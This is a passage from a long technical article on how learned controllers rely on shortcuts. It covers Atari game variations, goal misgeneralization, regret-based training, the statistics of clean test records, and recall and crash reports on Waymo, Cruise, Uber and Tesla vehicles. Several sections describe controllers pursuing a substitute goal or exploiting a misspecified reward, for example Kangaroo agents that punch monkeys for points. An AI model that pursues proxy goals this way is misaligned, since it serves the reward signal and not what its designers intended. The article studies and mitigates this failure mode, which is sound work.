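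To check that the changes were harmless, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one variation. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for 15 more. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games.

The exceptions were BankHeist, where scores fell slightly, and MsPacman, where they fell noticeably. The BankHeist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for robbing a bank, so it is easier only for people who can escape. The MsPacman variation changes the maze, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that did not work in the new one. They still count both variations as simplifications, but the human scores don't support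 this.

The controllers had trained for 200 million frames, the equivalent of more than a month of continuous play. The researchers measured how each one's score changed after subtracting what random play would earn:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}.$$

M and R are the controller's score and the score of random play on the original game, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores on the variation. A change of −100% means the controller did no better than random play. IMPALA's controllers lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based methods did worse overall. The table shows raw scores for six of the variations.

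| Variation | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the controller | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the controller's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

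In Freeway, the controller has to get a chicken across a road without touching the cars. When every car is stopped, this is trivial for a person, but the PPO controllers rarely managed it.

The scores reported by Blüml and colleagues support the claim that the controllers depended on something each variation changed. This is weaker than their conclusion that reward-trained controllers consistently rely on shortcuts. In Boxing, recognising one's own boxer by its shade is a reasonable rule when the shade never changes. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points, so controllers learned to stay at the bottom and punch. If such a controller scores nothing once the monkeys are gone, the scoring rule is at fault, because it rewarded the wrong behaviour in training too. Delfosse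 and colleagues got their own controllers to finish the level by adding a reward for approaching the joey.

Controllers that receive a list of objects did better in some respects. Colour changes barely affected them, and the tree-based ones lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based types lost a lot on most variations that changed the gameplay. An object list can stop a controller from relying on cues in an object's appearance, but not from relying on misleading relations between objects. In Pong, for example, the list includes the opponent's paddle as well as the ball, so a controller can still rely on the paddle's position instead of the ball's.

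### How earlier training shapes the goal

A game such as CoinRun compares one intended goal with one substitute. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked more broadly which of many new objects a controller will pursue, given everything it was trained on.

The researchers trained controllers in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve controllers learned one goal each. The researchers then trained copies of each on a second goal, which produced 96 more controllers. To test all 108, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the controller reached first, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

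The controllers mostly behaved consistently in these tests, although nothing in their training required it. For each controller, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object so that the difference between two objects' scores predicted how often the controller would choose one over the other. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time.

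Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' controller tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. The two studies used different mazes, objects and training, so neither result shows which feature controllers will follow in general.

A controller trained first on one object and then on another still favoured features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the controller favoured that feature more and the second object's new feature less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

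A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a controller adds up the values it gives to an object's colour and shape, and that training raises both equally until they total 1. Training on a red cross gives red 0.5 and cross 0.5. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies 0.5, so training adds only the other 0.5, split equally, and the values become 0.75 for red and 0.25 for diamond. If the second goal were a black diamond instead, diamond would reach 0.5. Cross stays at 0.5 in both cases because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This is gradient starvation again, except that the dominant feature comes from an earlier stage of training.

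Brown and Young turned a more detailed version of this idea into a prediction method. It represents a controller by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. If p is the predicted probability that the controller reaches its training goal, the simulation adjusts the numbers to increase

$$p + \tau\,h(p),$$

where h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and τ allows for controllers that pursue their goals imperfectly. The method predicted the preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence that the researchers had not used to fit it. They tested it only in these mazes, and fitting it requires data from similar controllers.

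Starting points can also matter when the rewards are equal. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that when an idealised language model mixes ready-made rules, the highest-reward rules that start out weighted more heavily gain weight relative to the other highest-reward rules.

### Training on the levels where the controller does worst

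Adding a few CoinRun levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference, but the researchers already knew which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find such levels automatically.

The method uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the controller's own. If V(π, θ) is controller π's expected score on level θ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its regret is

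$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta).$$

Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the substitute goal is to reach the corner. On levels with the cheese in the corner, a controller that pursues the substitute has no regret. A level is distinguishing if a controller that pursues the substitute perfectly can have regret greater than some amount C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the controller meets later.

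Ordinary reward training is meant to maximise the average score over the training levels, but in practice it gets only within some margin ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α is no larger than ε, some controller within that margin pursues the substitute perfectly and later falls short of the best score by more than βC. Its average training loss is at most α because it loses at most 1 on a share α of the training levels and nothing on the others. With α at 1%, ε at 0.02, β at 90% and C at 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 afterwards. Such a controller can therefore pass, but the theorem doesn't show that training will produce one.

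The alternative is to minimise the regret on whatever mix of levels is worst for the controller:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi, \Lambda),$$

where Λ is a mix of levels chosen by an adversary, and G(π, Λ) is the average regret over it. If a controller ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese away from the corner. The rare levels then become common in training until the controller learns to go to the cheese. The second theorem says that any controller within ε of the minimum will later fall short by at most ε, whatever mix of the available levels it meets. In the example, the limit is 0.02. The proof relies on the controller seeing which level it is in. Some controller then plays every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a controller within ε of it can't have a regret above ε anywhere.

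Using regret instead of the raw score matters because an adversary that only tried to lower the score could choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Every controller fails in those mazes, so they give no reason to prefer one goal to another. An adversary looking for high regret avoids them because their regret is zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compared training methods in grid worlds. Training on a fixed random mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels were rare. Existing methods that search for high-regret levels were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but some of their controllers still pursued the wrong goal. These methods don't always find the controller that the second theorem describes, partly because the best possible score on a level is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate the regret. The guarantee also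 weakens as the adversary gets worse at finding high-regret levels.

The designer doesn't need to know the substitute goal in advance, but the set of possible levels has to include some that expose it. In standard Pong, the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an adversary could reveal the shortcut only if someone first provided a version in which the paddle can move independently of the ball.

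The reward must also be correct on the levels that expose the substitute, and designers may not have thought about those cases. *CoinRun* describes a method that avoids this requirement, called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). The ACE controller kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any information about the reward there. In one situation where the standard controller got stuck, the ACE controller went back for the coin.

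## How little a clean test record proves about rare failures

An adversary that picks training levels can make a rare situation common. On a test drive, though, a car meets situations only as often as they occur on the road, so it may never meet the one that would expose a shortcut. How much a clean record proves therefore depends mostly on how long it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

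$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of tests with n independent trials would include at least one failure. A test with no failures therefore suggests a rate between zero and about 3/n, but it doesn't show where in that range the rate lies.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have done more than 30 operations. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%. Likewise, Jakobi's evolved robot turned the right way at the junction in all 60 of its real trials, but it could still turn the wrong way one time in twenty.

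For driving, it is easier to count miles. If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm), so after m miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/m.

### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its builder needs

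$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years. They argue that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

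### When the cue and its cause come apart

The network described earlier brakes for painted crossings instead of pedestrians. Suppose that somebody steps in front of the car away from a crossing once every million miles on average.

| Miles driven | Expected encounters | Chance of no encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 3 million | 3 | 5% |
| 50 million | 50 | about 2 in 10²² |

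If a controller fails in a situation that arises on average once per million miles, a million-mile test has about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of missing it. A fleet that then drives 50 million miles encounters it about 50 times. This is why such faults tend to appear after deployment, even when neither the controller nor the roads have changed.

A tester can encounter the event without noticing the fault, because the car may have been slowing down for some other reason or the pedestrian may have jumped back. If only one encounter in ten produces something a tester would notice, the million-mile test misses the fault 90% of the time.

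A clean record is even weaker evidence if the builder repeated the test until it came out clean. Suppose a controller's faults occur twice per million miles on average, and after each failed million-mile test the builder makes a change that doesn't help. Each new test has a 13.5% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean test in ten is 77%. Counting the miles from the failed tests would reveal the problem, but a builder who believes that each change fixed something has a reason to leave them out.

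### A different car on different roads

The rule of three also assumes that the controller stays the same and that the test miles are a random sample of the miles it will drive later. Both assumptions usually make the bound too optimistic.

An update can change which rule a controller follows. D'Amour and colleagues' retrained networks had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently under stress, so a retrained driving network may rely on cues that its predecessor ignored. Strictly speaking, its test record starts at zero miles. Moving to a new city doesn't change the controller, but it changes how often the cue and its cause occur separately. If people there cross away from the painted crossings ten times as often, the event in the example happens once every 100,000 miles. Test miles also aren't independent of one another, since a thousand trips through one junction mostly test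 that junction.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Most of its safety analysis combines all software releases, because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes per release for firm comparisons. Pooling is a sensible way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it provides much less evidence about the release now on the road. If a release had driven 10 million miles without a certain kind of failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3 per million miles. Treating 271.3 million clean miles as if one release had driven them all would give a bound of 0.011.

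Builders do have evidence besides mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence a builder already had. Suppose the builder thought there was a 10% chance that the controller contained the once-per-million-miles shortcut, and otherwise had no such fault. After a clean million miles, the chance falls to

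$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.37}{0.10 \times 0.37 + 0.90} \approx 4\%.$$

Someone who started at 50% would still be at 27%. The post likewise concludes, in general terms, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Fixing what the test found

Engineers also repair the faults that testing exposes. Whether this is enough depends on how the remaining failures are spread among faults. Suppose a controller has one fault that causes a failure every 10,000 miles, ten that each cause one every million miles, and a thousand that each cause one every 100 million miles. Assume, generously, that engineers notice every failure and that each repair fully fixes the fault and breaks nothing else.

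| Miles of testing and repair | Faults left | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,011 | 120 |
| 1 million | 994 | 13.6 |
| 2 million | 982 | 11.2 |
| 10 million | 905 | 9.0 |
| 100 million | 368 | 3.7 |

Repairing about 17 faults over the first million miles removes almost nine tenths of the failures, cutting the failure rate from 120 to 13.6. The next million miles would fall far short of another ninefold improvement, because nearly all the remaining failures come from faults that each show up too rarely to catch.

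In a 1984 paper on when to install repairs to ordinary software, Edward Adams of IBM assumed that each defect causes problems at random at its own rate, and estimated those rates from service records. About a third of the defects in the products he studied were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from a small number of frequent defects, which users found early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, Adams thought the typical user would do better to wait for a defect to cause trouble before installing the repair, partly because repairs introduce errors of their own.

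His defects were in handwritten code, where a repair changes a few identifiable lines. Retraining a network changes many weights at once, so the assumption that a repair breaks nothing else is even harder to defend. But one round of retraining on varied data can remove a whole family of rare failures if they share a cause. Xing and colleagues' robot improved on combinations of camera and task that were not in its added recordings. The thousand rare faults in the table might likewise come from a handful of shortcuts, but we can't tell from a failure count alone.

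### Proving ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers met the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems with a permitted failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without failure, which is about 342,000 years on one test rig or 342 years on a thousand.

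Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined two ways around this. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures seen during testing and repair, then extrapolate it, but they too need an excessive amount of testing to support claims at this level. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail one time in a thousand and do so independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a million. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption, and checking it at such low failure rates would take as much testing as before. There is particular reason to doubt it for learned controllers, because Murali and colleagues' networks learned the same shortcut from different random seeds. Three such networks would fail together when the cue failed, so voting would not help.

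Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most demanding reliability requirements often exceed what anyone can demonstrate, even though the system may meet them. Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that science can justify as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Their argument concerns what a builder is entitled to claim and leaves open whether a given system is reliable.

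Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Ashmore also argues that skipping quantification where it is possible can mean missing a chance to reduce risk. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

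Driving is easier to test than flight control. At 30 miles an hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is slightly easier to demonstrate than the mildest of Butler and Finelli's requirements. Injuries are far more common than deaths, and a fleet of taxis accumulates hours much faster than a test rig.

### What large fleets can now show

Kalra and Paddock were writing about the fleets that existed in 2016. Waymo alone has since driven almost the 275 million miles in their estimate, but largely while carrying paying passengers, and they hoped to have the evidence before cars were used that way. The mileage is now more than enough to assess common outcomes.

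*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers that covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It compares Waymo's reported crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same kinds of road. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the eleven crash types.

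The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In those years companies had to report even scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the researchers kept only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. IIHS gives no interval in its summary, but the randomness in a count of 64 would by itself put the reduction between about 59% and 75%. Judging which crashes a reasonable person would report adds further uncertainty. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

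Waymo's running figures through June 2026 show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo still doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison.

The human benchmark is the weakest part of these comparisons. Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, using a national estimate that may not suit each city and has no simple confidence interval. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for the time of day. The figures exclude freeways, and the cities have almost no snow. Staff can also advise a car remotely in unusual situations,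 so the record reflects the whole service, not just the car's software. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so even this comparison is impossible for them.

Still, a reduction this large is hard to explain away, and IIHS also found a large reduction using a different method. There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the human drivers around them.

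### A low average with a shortcut inside it

Waymo's overall drop in injury crashes hides large differences between crash types. Injury crashes at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, while rear-end crashes fell only from 169 to 88. These counts ignore who was at fault, so they don't show that Waymo's cars are poor at avoiding rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes became less frequent but rose from about a sixth of all injury crashes to nearly half, because the total fell by more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint that compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, points out that a type makes up a smaller share of crashes when its rate falls by more than the total. This happened with intersection crashes.

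A shortcut can cause too few crashes to show up even in a breakdown like this. Suppose Waymo's cars relied on a shortcut whose cue failed once per million miles, and one failure in a hundred injured somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, it would have caused about three of the roughly 180 injury crashes. A total of that size typically varies by about 13 in either direction by chance, so no analysis of the rate could detect the shortcut. To find it, somebody would have to read the individual crash reports or search specifically for rare failures.

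If the company expanded to a city where the cue failed a hundred times as often, the shortcut would cause one injury crash per million miles there. The fleet's total rate in that city would be about 1.7, two and a half times its old rate of 0.67 but still less than half of Waymo's overall human benchmark of 3.77.

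## What incident reports on automated vehicles reveal

A report on a single crash may contain evidence of a shortcut that is too rare to affect the crash rate. In the United States, such reports come mainly from two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a small number of crashes in depth, using the vehicle's data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, investigates possible defects and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers must file. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

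The manufacturer writes the recall report, so it largely decides how much to disclose. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but that field is blank or marked as not reported in seven reports filed between 2023 and 2026 by Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The useful information is in the description of the defect and the chronology.

Incident records vary in how clearly they show what the software relied on. The best specify which input or assumption failed. Others give only the circumstances, so outsiders have to infer the rule the software followed. The weakest don't even show whether the software missed an object or detected it and responded badly.

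### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
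|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

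The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road.

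The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only while it classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. If that is right, the crash is a real case of a system that recognizes pedestrians only at crosswalks. But the NTSB's description of the design shows only that location affected the predicted goal, not how it could have affected the classification. The bicycle might have caused the misclassification wherever she crossed. Testing the classifier on an edited scene with the same woman and bicycle on a crosswalk would help separate the two explanations.

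The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than it was allowed to apply. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It instead sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

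The car had room to stop. Within the software's braking limits (a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³), it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph. It was about 107 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her, and still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. But an operator could take over whenever the software seemed about to fail, so the 50,000 trips tested the software and the operators together. On this trip, the operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. A few months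 earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the new version would have avoided this crash. The simulation doesn't show which change made the difference, or whether the classifier still makes the same mistake with other people pushing bicycles.

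### Assumptions that the filings name

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. The Robot Report gave the car's speed as about 10 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

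According to the filing, the rear section was in plain view and slowing, but the software gave more weight to its mistaken expectation about the part it could no longer see. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The filing includes no figures for earlier testing and doesn't mention whether a trained network or a written rule produced the expectation.

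Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash and "determined that the issue would not recur", but its report describes no test that supports this. Cruise filed the report on 3 April, when the new software had been on the road for nine days at most.

A new software release also exposed a fault in Waymo's cars. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had features to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions,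 it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would move off to clear the path.

The two parts of the software caused this behaviour only in combination. The features for priority vehicles were older than the release, and the new prediction method gave them a wrong input. Miles driven before August could not have revealed the problem. The filing doesn't identify what in the scene led the new method to predict that the bus driver wanted to move.

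In May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley, which led to a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together: the pole stood within the road where the map showed no hard edge, the perception system had given it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby for the car to avoid.

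The list suggests that the low score had not mattered before because a road edge in the map or a neighbouring object would have kept the car away from poles elsewhere. A perception error could therefore remain hidden as long as those other cues were present. Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The filing doesn't explain the low score, so it is unclear whether the perception system now recognises poles by better features or merely scores them higher.

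### Cases where outsiders have to infer the rule

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured.

Waymo (2024) attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup was persistently not tracking behind the tow truck. These statements identify the unusual feature of the scene, but they are consistent with at least two assumptions the software might have made. One is that a vehicle moves in the direction it points, and the other is that a towed vehicle follows directly behind the one towing it.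 Each assumption would need a different test, and a repair could remove one and leave the other.

The second collision shows that the error was repeatable. Both cars approached the same odd arrangement from behind and failed in the same way, so adding more cars with the same software would not have guarded against the mistake.

The evidence is even weaker in the investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. Tesla announced in 2021 it was removing the forward radar from two models and relying on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

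By July 2026 the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Electrek, adds that glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA had sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. One was for everything connected with an internal document whose title roughly translates as "radar saves us". At the end of March the agency had moved the case to engineering analysis, the last stage before a recall decision, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese report.

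The system has no radar to fall back on, so it may depend on clear camera images, but the nine crashes are limited evidence for this because NHTSA was looking for crashes in poor visibility. A camera blinded by the sun is also a different problem from a shortcut, because a network that used all the right visual features would still fail if the image no longer contained them. It matters too whether the system recognised that its view was poor and warned the driver in time. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned one of the warnings from red to yellow and removed its sound.

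### Filings that leave the input unknown

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars had 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. That explanation is broad enough to cover very different faults. A thin chain might have returned too weak a signal, the software might have classified it as harmless, or the planner might have failed to act on a correct classification.

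A 2026 recall over freeway construction zones is just as ambiguous, despite its detailed chronology. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove into closed lanes because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only a recognition failure would point to the features the software used to identify such zones.

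Some filings make it fairly clear that the car failed even though it had detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This restriction narrows the range of conditions in which the controller has to be robust, but does not change how it behaves in a flood.

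### Which part of the system failed

None of the seven recall filings states which parts of the software are trained networks. The NTSB explains how Uber's software combined lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects, but not which features distinguished a bicycle from a vehicle. It is therefore often less clear what kind of fault occurred than which assumption failed. In the table, "named" means the official record identifies an input or assumption, and "inferred" means outsiders have to work it out.

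| Incident | Input or assumption | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian | Named for the path prediction, unknown for the classification | Design rules, a missing requirement for jaywalkers, and human supervision; possibly also a learned classifier |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Named | Motion prediction, learned or written |
| Waymo, school buses in autumn 2025 | Named | New prediction method combined with a rule about priority vehicles |
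| Waymo, utility pole | Named in part | Perception score and incomplete map |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Inferred | Motion prediction, learned or written |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Inferred | Unsettled: sensing, warnings or driver supervision |
| Waymo, construction zones | Unknown | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unknown | Detection or response |
| Waymo, flooded road | Water detected | Response |

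The clearest entries mostly concern assumptions that engineers can state in a sentence, such as "discard the past positions when the class changes". This may be because written rules are easier to trace than a network's use of features, so reports could make such rules seem to cause a larger share of failures than they do. Even the investigation of the Tempe crash, the most thorough one here, explains the rules that acted on the classification much better than it explains the classification itself.

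Incident reports are also a poor guide to how often an assumption fails, because they leave out the times it held. A bus whose front is hidden usually does keep moving, and a vehicle usually does go in the direction it points. Nobody publishes how often Cruise's software correctly predicted the movement of a bus's hidden front.

Which failures get reported depends on who is monitoring the vehicles. Waymo says its own monitoring detected the first known school-bus event, on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation the following month because of a media report about a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Atlanta on that date. In Austin, school buses carry cameras that photograph passing vehicles, and the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars by late November. None of the incidents in Waymo's recall involved a collision. A similar fault around delivery vans could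 easily have gone unreported, because they have no such cameras and no school district counting violations.

### After the fix

Several of these failures, or similar ones, recurred after a company had responded. Waymo began releasing its improved software for gates and chains on 7 November 2024 and had it in every car by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions was on 11 December, and the filing doesn't include the software version that car was running. Waymo claims only that the update made such collisions much less likely.

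The construction-zone failures recurred in a different form. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Missing a sign at a ramp and driving between cones may involve different features, so the April measures may have worked for the situation they addressed. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software in June, and made its cars drive more slowly wherever they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

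The school-bus case has the longest record of what happened after a fix. Waymo finished installing its update on 17 November 2025. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. However, the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had implemented a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In its recall filing of 10 December, Waymo listed 12 citations that it considered related to the fault, the last from 14 November.

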